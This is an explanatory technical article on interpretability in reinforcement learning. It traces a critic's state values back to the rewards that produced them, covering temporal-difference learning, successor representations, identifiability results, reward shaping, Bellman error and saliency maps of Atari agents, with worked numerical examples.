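# Tracing a trained critic's state values back to the rewards they came from

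## What does it mean to ask where a state's value came from?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers it receives as it acts in an environment. Many such agents include a critic, a learned function V(s) that estimates the discounted reward the agent will still collect from a state s. Because the critic gives each state only one number, a value of 5.22 can stand for either a large reward that the agent will probably miss or a small one that it is almost certain to get.

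Researchers have proposed several ways to recover the missing detail after training. Some map the parts of an image that affect the value, or estimate which events lie ahead. Others read facts from the network's hidden layers, or trace a value to individual items of training data. These methods address different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### States, policies and critics

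The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position in a maze. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

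Rewards that arrive later count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, as 9 if it arrives one step later, and as 8.1 one step after that. The value of a state is the average of the discounted total over everything that is random in the policy and the environment:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

A state's value always depends on the agent's policy. The same maze cell has one value for an agent that wanders at random and another for an agent that heads straight for the exit.

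In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than average. A3C, a well-known algorithm of this kind, learns a policy and a value function jointly (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The actor and critic often share most of one neural network, so a feature an analyst finds in the shared layers may serve the actor, the critic or both.

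Take an environment with a start state S that always leads, without reward, to a junction J. From J the agent gets an apple worth 4 with probability 0.7 or a gem worth 10 with probability 0.3, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9:

V(J) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8

V(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.22

The apple contributes 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 of the 5.22 at S, and the gem contributes 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70. Each amount is an expected-reward share, the part of V(s) due to one particular future reward under a stated policy and environment. Anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards can calculate the shares, but the critic's output alone is not enough, because a guaranteed reward of 5.8 at the end of the same path would also give 5.22.

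### How a critic learns an amount without a source

A critic normally has no table of probabilities, so it has to learn from experience. The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that followed the visit to s, and moves V(s) towards that total.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates predictions without waiting for the final outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results on it and explained it with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a TD method raises the prediction for days like Monday straight away. The simplest version, TD(0), uses the formula of ordinary supervised learning but replaces the actual outcome with the next prediction.

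For a critic, the update works as follows. The agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. The algorithm looks up its current estimate V(s′) and forms a target, r + γV(s′). The gap between this target and V(s) is the TD error. The algorithm then closes a fraction η of the gap, where η is the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Bootstrapping means using the current estimate for the next state as part of the target. A worked table in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how this spreads the effect of a single reward backwards. The algorithm is Q-learning, a TD method that stores a value for each action in each state. The environment is a row of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ is 0.9, η is 1 and every stored value starts at 0. In the first episode the agent steps off the end, and the stored value of that step becomes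 1. In the second episode the step from the middle cell towards the end gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the corresponding step from the first cell gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Only the last cell's value is calculated directly from the reward, while the other two are calculated from the value stored for the next cell.

The same thing happens with the apple and the gem. Suppose η = 0.5, all values start at 0, and the first two episodes begin at J. The agent gets an apple in the first episode, which moves V(J) from 0 to 2, and a gem in the second, which moves V(J) from 2 to 6. A third episode begins at S. When the agent steps to J, V(S) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 2.7. The update at S would have been identical if the 6 at J had come from a single reward of 12, because the formula uses only the size of V(J), not which rewards produced it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think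 Would Happen?*, describe such value functions as an information bottleneck and prove that the values alone are not always enough to recover the lost information.

Monte Carlo estimation also loses the label, because it adds the rewards together before storing anything. But if the critic is a table, every reward that moved V(s) arrived after a visit to s, which TD learning doesn't guarantee. Many practical algorithms fall between the two, and they also store one number per state. As Murphy explains, an n-step method adds up n actual rewards and uses a stored estimate for the rest, while TD(λ) takes a weighted average of these estimates over all values of n. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step update above, and λ = 1 gives the full Monte Carlo total.

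When the critic is a neural network, all states share the same weights, and each TD update changes those weights instead of a single table entry, so a reward collected in one part of the environment can shift the values of states that the agent did not visit in that episode. According to Murphy, TD learning in a table converges to the correct values under suitable conditions but may diverge with a nonlinear network. Some of a deep critic's output may therefore be error.

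### Keeping the label: the successor representation

An algorithm can keep track of sources if it stores more than one number for each state. The successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, stores where the agent is likely to go. For a starting state s and any other state j, the entry M(s,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j under a given policy. In the convention of Carvalho and colleagues, counting begins with the next step, and a visit on that step has full weight:

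M(s,j) = E[ 1(s₁ = j) + γ 1(s₂ = j) + γ² 1(s₃ = j) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state after one step, and 1(s₁ = j) equals 1 if that state is j and 0 otherwise.

The link with value takes only a few lines. Write r(j) for the reward on reaching state j. The reward at step t is r(j) for whichever state j the agent has reached, so it equals the sum over all states j of 1(sₜ = j) r(j). Put this into the definition of V(s) and group the terms by state instead of by time. Each r(j) is a constant and comes out of the average. What remains beside it is exactly M(s,j), which gives

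V(s) = Σⱼ M(s,j) r(j)

Each term in this sum is an expected-reward share. In the example, M(S,J) = 1, M(S,apple) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and M(S,gem) = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The shares are 1 × 0 = 0 for the junction, 0.63 × 4 = 2.52 for the apple and 0.27 × 10 = 2.70 for the gem.

M(s,j) is also the sensitivity of V(s) to the reward at j. If r(j) rises by one unit while the policy and the environment stay fixed, V(s) rises by M(s,j). Rewards can rank differently by sensitivity than by share. V(S) is more than twice as sensitive to the apple's worth (0.63) as to the gem's (0.27), but the gem has the larger share because it is worth more. A share can also be negative, when r(j) is a penalty, so a value near zero may be the sum of a large gain and a large loss.

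The policy must be held fixed because M depends heavily on it. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two policies for an agent in the same small grid. For one cell on the shortest route to the goal, the entry of M from the agent's position is 0.66 under the optimal policy and 0.16 under a random one. For a cell close to the agent, the random policy gives 5.97 because the agent keeps wandering back to it. Changing the environment's transitions also changes M, often for many pairs of states at once, because M records only the accumulated visits and not the individual steps that led to them.

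An algorithm can learn M from experience with the same kind of TD update that it uses for V, except that the error is a list of numbers, one for each possible destination, instead of a single number. The main practical drawback is that a table of M needs an entry for every pair of states, which is infeasible for an agent that sees video frames.

Successor features deal with this by counting features of states instead of the states themselves. Let φ(s) be a short list of measurements of a state, and let ψ(s) be the expected discounted sum of those measurements over future states. If the reward in every state is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then V(s) is the same weighted sum of ψ(s). In the example, the two features "holds an apple" and "holds a gem" give ψ(S) = (0.63, 0.27) and w = (4, 10), and the shares are the same as before. When each state has its own feature, successor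 features are the same as the successor representation.

The features limit how finely a state's value can be divided. A single feature, "holds a prize", with a weight of 5.8 gives the right total of 5.22 at S but does not divide it between apple and gem. The successor representation has the same limit at the level of states. If the agent opened one chest that held either an apple or a gem, and the state description were the same in both cases, M would give one term of 0.9 × 5.8. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of learned features does not necessarily recover the reward, so designers typically add a training penalty on the mismatch. If some mismatch remains, the explanation leaves a residual, a part of the critic's output that it does not account for.

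### Four questions about one number

Researchers have no agreed way to classify methods for explaining reinforcement learning. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts them by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a particular action. None of these covers a critic's estimate of a state's value. An earlier scheme by Milani and co-authors, which Saulières describes, comes closer. It has one category for the state features that affect a decision, another for long-term behaviour, and a third for both past experiences and components of the decision process. The third category is too broad for identifying the sources of a value, because it groups the rewards an agent has received with the rewards its environment offers.

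Four questions need to be kept apart. The answers in the middle column are illustrations for the state S.

| Question | What an answer might look like | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which future rewards does the value predict? | 2.52 from the apple and 2.70 from the gem | Successor representation, belief maps, temporal decomposition |
| Which past rewards produced the value? | Seven apples and three gems from ten training episodes | Training-data attribution |
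| Which features of the input raise the value? | The pixels that show the path to J | Saliency and perturbation maps, Shapley values |
| What does the network represent internally? | A hidden unit that is active when a gem is near | Network dissection, probes |

The methods in the first row work with future events. A belief map is a table or network of expected discounted future visits that the algorithm trains alongside the value function. Temporal decomposition splits a value by when the rewards will arrive.

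Attributing a value to input features is different from tracing it to rewards. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects the output, a perturbation map does so by altering the parts one at a time, and Shapley values divide the output among the features by a fixed rule. Suppose a signpost at S always points towards J. Covering it up might lower the critic's output sharply, and a saliency map would rightly mark it as important. But the signpost carries no reward, so its expected-reward share is zero. Yau and colleagues point out more generally that explanations borrowed from image classifiers highlight what in the present situation drives an action, but leave out what the action should achieve.

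The same paper also separates its aim from the study of a network's internal computations. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from hidden activations, may show that the network distinguishes gems from apples. But the critic might not use that distinction to compute the value, particularly if the actor shares those layers and needs the distinction to choose a direction.

A training source of V(s) is a reward received during training whose updates helped to produce the stored value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure this kind of dependence by removing data. They estimate the value of one policy from data, such as intensive care records, that a different policy generated, and they define the influence of a recorded step as the change in the estimate when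 that step is left out. If an estimate depends heavily on a few steps, a clinician can check whether those steps are typical or mistaken.

For some of Gottesman and colleagues' estimators, the values are a fixed matrix times the list of recorded rewards. This has the same form as V(s) = Σ M(s,j) r(j), which may be one reason the two questions are easily confused. But the entries of M refer to states the agent may visit in future, while those of the fixed matrix refer to particular steps in a data set. Gottesman and colleagues draw a similar contrast with earlier work by Munos and Moore, who used "influence" for the effect of changing the reward at a state.

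The choice of comparison affects the answer even in the small example where two episodes took V(J) from 0 to 2 and then to 6. The final 6 is the sum of 0.25 × 4 = 1 from the apple and 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the gem. If the gem's reward had been zero, V(J) would have ended at 1, a fall of 5. If the gem episode had never happened, V(J) would have stayed at 2, a fall of 4. Neither figure matches the gem's expected-reward share at J, which is 3.0.

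### When past and future rewards come apart

The two accounts come to attribute nearly the same shares of the stored value to apples and gems if the critic is a table, the policy and environment stay the same, and the agent gathers plenty of data with a suitably shrinking learning rate. Even then, one account is in terms of kinds of future event and the other is in terms of individual episodes in a training log. When those conditions don't hold, the amounts attributed to apples and gems also differ.

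The first case is a change of policy. Suppose the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 come from the actor's own choices at J, and an engineer replaces the actor with one that always takes the gem. The gem's share of the expected reward at S becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the apple's becomes 0. The critic still outputs 5.22 until it is updated again, and apples remain among the training sources of that value.

A change in the environment has a similar effect. If someone replaces the gems with an empty cell after training, the rewards still ahead of S are worth 2.52. The other 2.70 of the critic's output is a residual that the rewards now available don't explain, but the training log contains the gems that produced it. Conversely, a reward that first appears after training can have a large expected-reward share without being a training source of any value.

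The two accounts can differ because of the training data alone. Suppose the training set has ten episodes. One starts at S, passes through J and ends with an apple. The other nine start at J, and six of them end with an apple and three with a gem. If the algorithm repeats its TD updates over this set until the values settle, V(J) becomes the average of seven apples worth 4 each and three gems worth 10 each, which is 5.8, and V(S) becomes 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.22. More than half of the value at S comes from gems, although no gem followed a visit to S. Monte Carlo estimation on the same ten episodes gives V(S) = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, all of it from the one apple.

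Luck in sampling can also make the learned share of a reward differ from its true share. With five apples and five gems in the set, and the one episode from S unchanged, TD learning would settle at V(J) = 7 and V(S) = 6.3. Gems would account for 4.5 of the value at S, although their true share would still be 2.70. Yau and colleagues give several reasons why learned values and later behaviour fail to match, including chance in the environment, differences between training and test environments, systematic bias in the learning method and the use of replay buffers, which store old experience for the algorithm to reuse.

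Part of a state's value may also come from its initial value rather than from any reward. In the two-episode example, V(J) began at 0. If it had begun at 8, a quarter of that would have remained after both updates, so 2 of J's final value of 8 would have been left over from initialization.

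## Can the value function alone reveal which rewards it stands for?

An analyst can use a trained critic to compute the value of any state. Whether those values determine the rewards behind them depends on what else the analyst knows, and two published results seem to conflict. Yau and colleagues proved that an agent's values do not in general determine which future it expects, while Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, showed that under certain conditions the exact next state can be inferred from them.

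### Two routes worth the same

Both results use action values, or Q-values. Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy might choose.

According to Theorem 1 of Yau and colleagues, no one can interpret an agent's values after training in any decision process that has more than one optimal policy. Their proof uses a small problem with no discounting or randomness. An episode starts at s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, and neither gives a reward. One more action ends the episode. At s₁, a₀ gives a reward of 2 and a₁ gives 1, while at s₂, a₀ gives 1 and a₁ gives 2. An agent can collect at most 2, through either s₁ or s₂. Both actions at s₀ therefore have an optimal Q-value of 2, and V(s₀) is 2 whichever route the agent takes, so no one can tell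 from V(s₀) which of the two rewards of 2 lies ahead.

Agents with the same Q-values may take different routes, so an engineer can't reliably train a second model to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values. Yau and colleagues also found a tie in an agent they trained on Taxi, a standard test in which a car must pick up and deliver a passenger. When they compared the future states expected after the best and second-best actions, they saw two distinct routes that were equally good. They could make this comparison only because they had recorded expected future visits in a belief map during training.

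The theorem's wording is broader than its proof. The proof shows that V(s₀) does not reveal the route, but it doesn't consider an analyst who also has the policy. If the actor always picks a₀ at s₀, the reward ahead is the 2 at s₁. If it picks each action half the time and then acts optimally, each of the two rewards contributes 1 to the expected reward. Knowing the environment and its rewards but not the policy is less useful here, because the analyst can list the two best routes but can't choose between them.

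The theorem also does not cover problems with a single optimal policy. If the agent has learned to act optimally, an analyst who knows the environment and rewards can calculate that policy and follow it forward.

In their conclusion, Yau and colleagues go further and claim to have proved that no post-hoc method could generate explanations of this kind. The claim is reasonable for an agent that stores only a table of Q-values. But the proof doesn't address the hidden layers of a deep critic, which might separate outcomes that its output does not.

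### A second world with the same values

A unique optimal policy does not help an analyst who sees only values. In the earlier example, S leads to J, and J leads to an apple worth 4 with probability 0.7 or a gem worth 10 with probability 0.3. If chance alone decides what happens at J, the agent has no choices, so there is only one policy and Theorem 1 does not apply.

In a second world, J always leads to a chest worth 5.8, a reward the agent never receives in the first world. With γ still at 0.9, V(J) is again 5.8 and V(S) is again 5.22. Terminal states have a value of 0 in both worlds because no reward follows them. The same critic is therefore perfect for both worlds, and more training would not change that.

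Knowing the possible rewards can sometimes settle the matter. If the analyst knows that every episode ends with either an apple worth 4 or a gem worth 10, the probability p of an apple must satisfy 4p + 10(1 − p) = 5.8, which gives p = 0.7. The value then does reveal its sources, but only because there are two outcomes. If the agent might also find a pear worth 1, many sets of probabilities fit:

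| Apple (4) | Gem (10) | Pear (1) | V(J) | Part due to the gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

### Recovering the next state from known rewards

The problem is much easier in a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has only one possible next state. Adamczyk starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the state that follows:

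Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′)

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. If the analyst knows the reward and the discount factor, the value of s′ is the only unknown:

V(s′) = [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)] / γ

If no two states have the same value, only one state can match. In Adamczyk's notation the solution is

s′ = V⁻¹( [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)] / γ )

where V⁻¹ means looking up a state by its value. At S there is only one action, so Q is equal to V(S). The formula gives (5.22 − 0) / 0.9 = 5.8, and J is the only state with that value. The method fails at J itself, because chance picks the outcome and the end states all have a value of 0.

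Once the analyst has found the next state for every action, they need only the policy to calculate every expected-reward share. They can follow the agent forward from any state and discount each reward along the way. A critic that outputs only V is less useful. If the actor is deterministic and the analyst knows the reward for the action it takes, V(s) can replace Q(s,a) in the formula, which then gives only the next state under that policy.

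Real critics are not exact, so Adamczyk also worked out how much error the method tolerates. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the true values of any two states differ by more than δ. The calculated value of s′ can be wrong by ε/γ, because the formula divides the error in Q by γ, and the stored value of s′ can be wrong by another ε. The correct state is sure to be the closest match if these two errors together come to less than half the gap:

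ε < δ / (2/γ + 2)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.237δ. If the two closest states differ in value by 1, every estimate must be accurate to within about 0.24.

For continuous states, the method returns a nearby state instead of an exact match. If V changes by more than L per unit of distance between any two states, the error in the predicted state is less than (1 + γ)ε / (γL), or about 2.11 ε/L when γ = 0.9.

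Adamczyk tested the discrete version on an empty 5 × 5 grid with four moves and γ = 0.99. He drew each cell's reward at random between −1 and 1, and kept 20 reward functions for each of several approximate gap sizes. With precise values, the method found the correct next state for every cell and move. He then made the values less precise by stopping the calculation early, and reports that the results support the bound.

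Random rewards make ties very unlikely, which favours the method. In a more typical grid task, every step carries the same penalty and the goal is in one corner, so a cell's optimal value depends only on its distance from the goal, and the 25 cells have only nine different values. Restricting the search to neighbouring cells doesn't help, because in most positions two of the neighbours are equally close to the goal.

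Large problems are difficult even without exact ties. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, all values lie between −10 and 10. Among a million states, the closest two differ by at most about 0.00002, so the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.000005.

The condition for continuous states is stricter still. On an N × N grid of points with spacing 1/N, it requires N² values that are all more than L/N apart. Their range would be roughly L × N, which grows without limit as the grid gets finer. Bounded rewards don't allow that, so the condition can't hold for states with two or more coordinates that vary freely. It can hold for states that lie along a line, such as positions on a track.

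The two results are therefore compatible. In the problem that Yau and colleagues constructed, s₁ and s₂ both have a value of 2. Their proof relies on this tie, which violates Adamczyk's condition. For such cases, Adamczyk suggests listing all the states that have the required value and narrowing the list, either by ruling out states too far away to reach in one step or by repeating the search with value functions for other policies or tasks in the same environment.

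Even when all state values differ, two actions can still have the same Q-value. With γ = 0.9, an action that gives an immediate reward of 1.8 and leads to a state worth 8 has a Q-value of 9, as does an action that gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10. The analyst can work out where both actions lead, but needs the policy to know which one the agent takes.

### Recovering rewards from known transitions

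The Bellman equation also works in the other direction, for an analyst who knows the policy and the environment's transition probabilities (its dynamics) but not its rewards. Let R(s) be the average reward on the step out of s under the policy. Then

R(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where the average is over the possible next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same relation for all states at once as V = (I − γT)⁻¹R. T is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, every value function corresponds to exactly one reward function of this kind.

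*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. If both the policy and the value function are known, only one reward function fits. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a single expert's policy alone is much less informative, because it is consistent with any value function, which leaves one free number for every state.

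The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ is a version of the successor representation that also counts the current state. The analyst can therefore divide V(s) into a share for each state from which a reward arrives. In the example, R(S) = 5.22 − 0.9 × 5.8 = 0 and R(J) = 5.8 − 0 = 5.8. All of V(S) comes from the step out of J, which contributes 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.22. The analyst can thus rule out a reward on the way from S to J, which would not be possible from V(S) alone.

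However, the equation gives only the average reward for the step out of J, not the sources of that reward. Suppose the analyst knows that J leads to an apple with probability 0.7 and a gem with probability 0.3. If the apple is worth x and the gem y, the values establish only that 0.7x + 0.3y = 5.8. The apple and gem could be worth 4 and 10, 5.8 and 5.8, or 7 and 3, in which case the gem would contribute 3.0, 1.74 or 0.9 to V(J), respectively. Two rewards that always arrive on the same step, such as one for picking up a coin and one for finishing a level, likewise appear only as a sum.

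Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this limit in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even a complete table of Q-values, together with the policy and the dynamics, determines the rewards only up to what they call S′-redistribution, which is any change to the rewards for different next states that keeps the average for each state and action the same.

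The ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the environment gave the reward for the apple one step later, when the agent left the apple's cell, that cell would have a value of 4 and the gem's cell a value of 10. The equation would then recover both rewards.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose a designer alters J so that it always leads to the gem. The three pairs of rewards that fitted the old values now give V(J) values of 10, 5.8 and 3, respectively. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen in any environment. Wherever the transitions change, the average reward could be any number, because for each number some reward function fits the original Q-values and produces it.

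### Rewards that designers add for guidance

The rewards an analyst recovers this way are the ones the agent trained on, which may include some that aren't part of the task. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning (reward shaping). *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early attempt by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

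Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. After discounting, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. If states that end an episode have a potential of 0, only −Φ at the starting state remains, so the new value function is V(s) − Φ(s) under any policy. The value of every action in a given state changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens earlier results on the conditions under which potential-based shaping is the only added reward that always keeps the best actions the same.

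Shaping can change the sources of a value without changing the value itself. Give J a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. The step from S to J now pays a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the step out of J pays 2 less than before, so the apple brings 2 and the gem brings 8. The value of S is the same in both cases, but its sources are different:

| Source of the value at S | Original rewards | With shaping |
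|---|---|---|
| Step from S to J | 0 | 1.80 |
| Apple | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| Gem | 2.70 | 2.16 |
| V(S) | 5.22 | 5.22 |

An analyst can't detect the shaping from the policy or, in this case, from the total reward of an episode that starts at S. Under both sets of rewards, the discounted total is 3.6 if the episode ends with an apple and 9 if it ends with a gem. But the value of J falls from 5.8 to 3.8, so an analyst who knows the dynamics can detect the shaping by checking every state. The equation for R(s) then gives 1.8 for S and 3.8 for J. These are the average rewards the agent trained on, and dividing them into task reward and shaping bonus requires knowing Φ.

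In the extreme case, the designer sets each state's potential equal to its optimal value. Klassen notes that the new optimal value is then 0 in every state. In the example, an apple would bring 4 − 5.8 = −1.8 and a gem 10 − 5.8 = 4.2, so the expected reward is 0. A critic that outputs 0 for every state can therefore be accurate even when every episode ends in a substantial gain or loss.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential function.

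Skalse and colleagues point out that Q-values and episode totals leave different ambiguities about the rewards. S′-redistribution changes episode totals but not Q-values, while shaping changes Q-values but can leave episode totals the same. In the example, accurate values for the original rewards show that the step from S to J gives no reward, and the totals of 3.6 and 9 then determine that the apple is worth 4 and the gem 10.

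### Small inconsistencies and large errors

So far the critic's values have been accurate. When they are inaccurate, the equation for R(s) still gives an answer, but that answer can be wrong. For example, if a critic puts V(S) at 5.72 instead of 5.22, the equation gives a reward of 0.5 for the step from S to J, when the true reward is 0.

An analyst who knows the true rewards can compare them with the ones the critic's values imply. The difference is the Bellman error, which for a critic's estimate V̂ is

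V̂(s) − ( R(s) + γ E[V̂(s′)] )

If the Bellman error is zero for every state, the critic is exactly right. But a small Bellman error doesn't reliably mean that the values are nearly right, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Suppose γ is 0.99 and a critic overestimates every state by 100. The Bellman error is only 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1, because the overestimates on the two sides of the equation mostly cancel. Another critic, whose errors are +1 or −1 at random, also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although the errors in its values are a hundred times smaller.

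The error in a state's value is the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors from that state onwards, just as the value itself is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Small errors in the same direction therefore add up over a long future. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that with γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. With γ = 0.9, their formula gives a range of about 0.53 to 10.

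Incomplete data make the problem worse. Suppose all rewards are zero and a data set contains one step, from s₀ to s₁, but no step out of s₁. A critic with V(s₀) = 9 and V(s₁) = 10 has no Bellman error on this data set when γ = 0.9, although both true values are 0. Any other pair of values in the same ratio would fit equally well.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in five simulated movement tasks. They compared Bellman residual minimization, which reduces the Bellman error directly, with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains the critic towards targets that it holds fixed for a time. The training data came from noisy versions of an expert policy, and the researchers estimated the true values by running the expert itself. Two of the results show the pattern:

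| Task and noise level | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | Residual minimization | 2.02 | 36% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | Residual minimization | 0.07 | 63% |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 10% |

The Bellman error can still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error among critics trained by the same algorithm when the data came from the policy being evaluated. But recovering rewards close to the true ones does not confirm that the critic's values are accurate. A more direct check is to run the policy from a sample of states and compare the critic's output with the discounted rewards that follow.

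### What each kind of access identifies

The table assumes that the critic's values are accurate, except where it mentions a mismatch.

| What the analyst has | What it identifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One value, V(s) | The expected discounted total from s | The number, size, timing and probability of the rewards |
| All state values | How the expected total differs between states | Rewards and transitions, since some set of rewards fits any transitions |
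| All values and the policy | Which action the agent takes when two actions tie | Where the actions lead and what they pay |
| All values, the policy and the dynamics | The average reward on the step out of each state | How that average divides among outcomes or kinds of event |
| All action values and the rewards | The next state after each action, if there is no chance and all state values differ | Which action the agent takes when two actions tie |
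| The policy, dynamics and rewards | Every expected-reward share, even without the critic | Whether the critic's output matches their sum or leaves a residual |
| The network weights | The critic's output and hidden activations for any input | Whether the activations distinguish between outcomes that have the same value |
| The training log | The rewards the agent received and, with the algorithm and initial weights, the training sources of a value | Which rewards lie ahead if the policy or environment has changed |

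## What do saliency and perturbation maps of a critic show?

Saliency and perturbation maps show which parts of an image a critic's output depends on. Making them requires only the critic's weights, not the training rewards, the policy or the environment's dynamics, so they are easy to apply to a finished agent.

### Gradient saliency

Suppose the critic's input is a video frame. For each pixel xᵢ, the partial derivative ∂V/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the critic's output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. A gradient saliency map, or Jacobian map, shows the absolute size of this derivative at every pixel:

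Gᵢ(s) = | ∂V(s) / ∂xᵢ |

One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives at once.

A derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose a critic's output rises from 0 to 5.22 as a signpost's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 5.22 above that. At full brightness the derivative is 0, so the signpost doesn't appear on the map, even though blacking it out would reduce the output to 0. To avoid this problem, a later refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

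### Perturbation saliency

The alternative is to make a larger change to one part of the image and measure the effect. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at a chosen location and fades to 0 over the surrounding pixels. The altered frame mixes the two, pixel by pixel:

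I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the critic's output:

S = ½ [ V(I) − V(I′) ]²

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map of an 80 × 80 frame requires 256 altered frames. They used the same procedure for the actor, with the action scores in place of V. They chose a blur because a grey square would add new edges and a new colour, and the network might respond to those too. They interpret blurring the ball in Pong as making its position less certain.

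Squaring removes the sign, so an object that raises the value looks the same as one that lowers it by the same amount. Squaring also means that halving a change reduces the saliency to a quarter, so the numbers on the map are not amounts of reward and don't add up to V(s). An important object can also be missing from the map. If two signposts carry the same message and either is enough for the critic to compute the same value, blurring only one leaves the output unchanged.

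### What researchers inferred from Atari agents

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew gradient maps for an agent that played Enduro, a racing game. Their network has one stream that estimates V(s) and another that estimates each action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). The value stream's map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map was nearly empty on a clear road but highlighted a car immediately ahead. Wang and colleagues inferred that the value stream had learned to respond to anything that could affect later performance, and the advantage stream to cars that required an immediate choice.

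The value stream in that network outputs the unweighted average of the Q-values over all actions, including those the agent would never choose, because the network subtracts the average advantage before combining the two streams. The value stream is therefore not quite a critic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction moves its output away from the true state value, but they accepted this because it made training more stable.

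In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made gradient maps for deep Q-networks, which output a Q-value for each action. In several games the maps highlighted the displayed score. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the second screen differs from the first only in the score. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that reliance on the score stopped agents from applying what they had learned on the first screen to the second, and suggested training an agent without the score pixels.

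They also studied Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. One map highlighted a diver that the agent then shot at, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken it for an enemy. They got stronger evidence by comparing value estimates across many recorded states. The estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but they were no higher when a diver was available or on board. The game rewards the player for divers only when the player surfaces with six, and this agent never collected more than two. The map therefore highlighted the diver even though it was not a source of the predicted reward.

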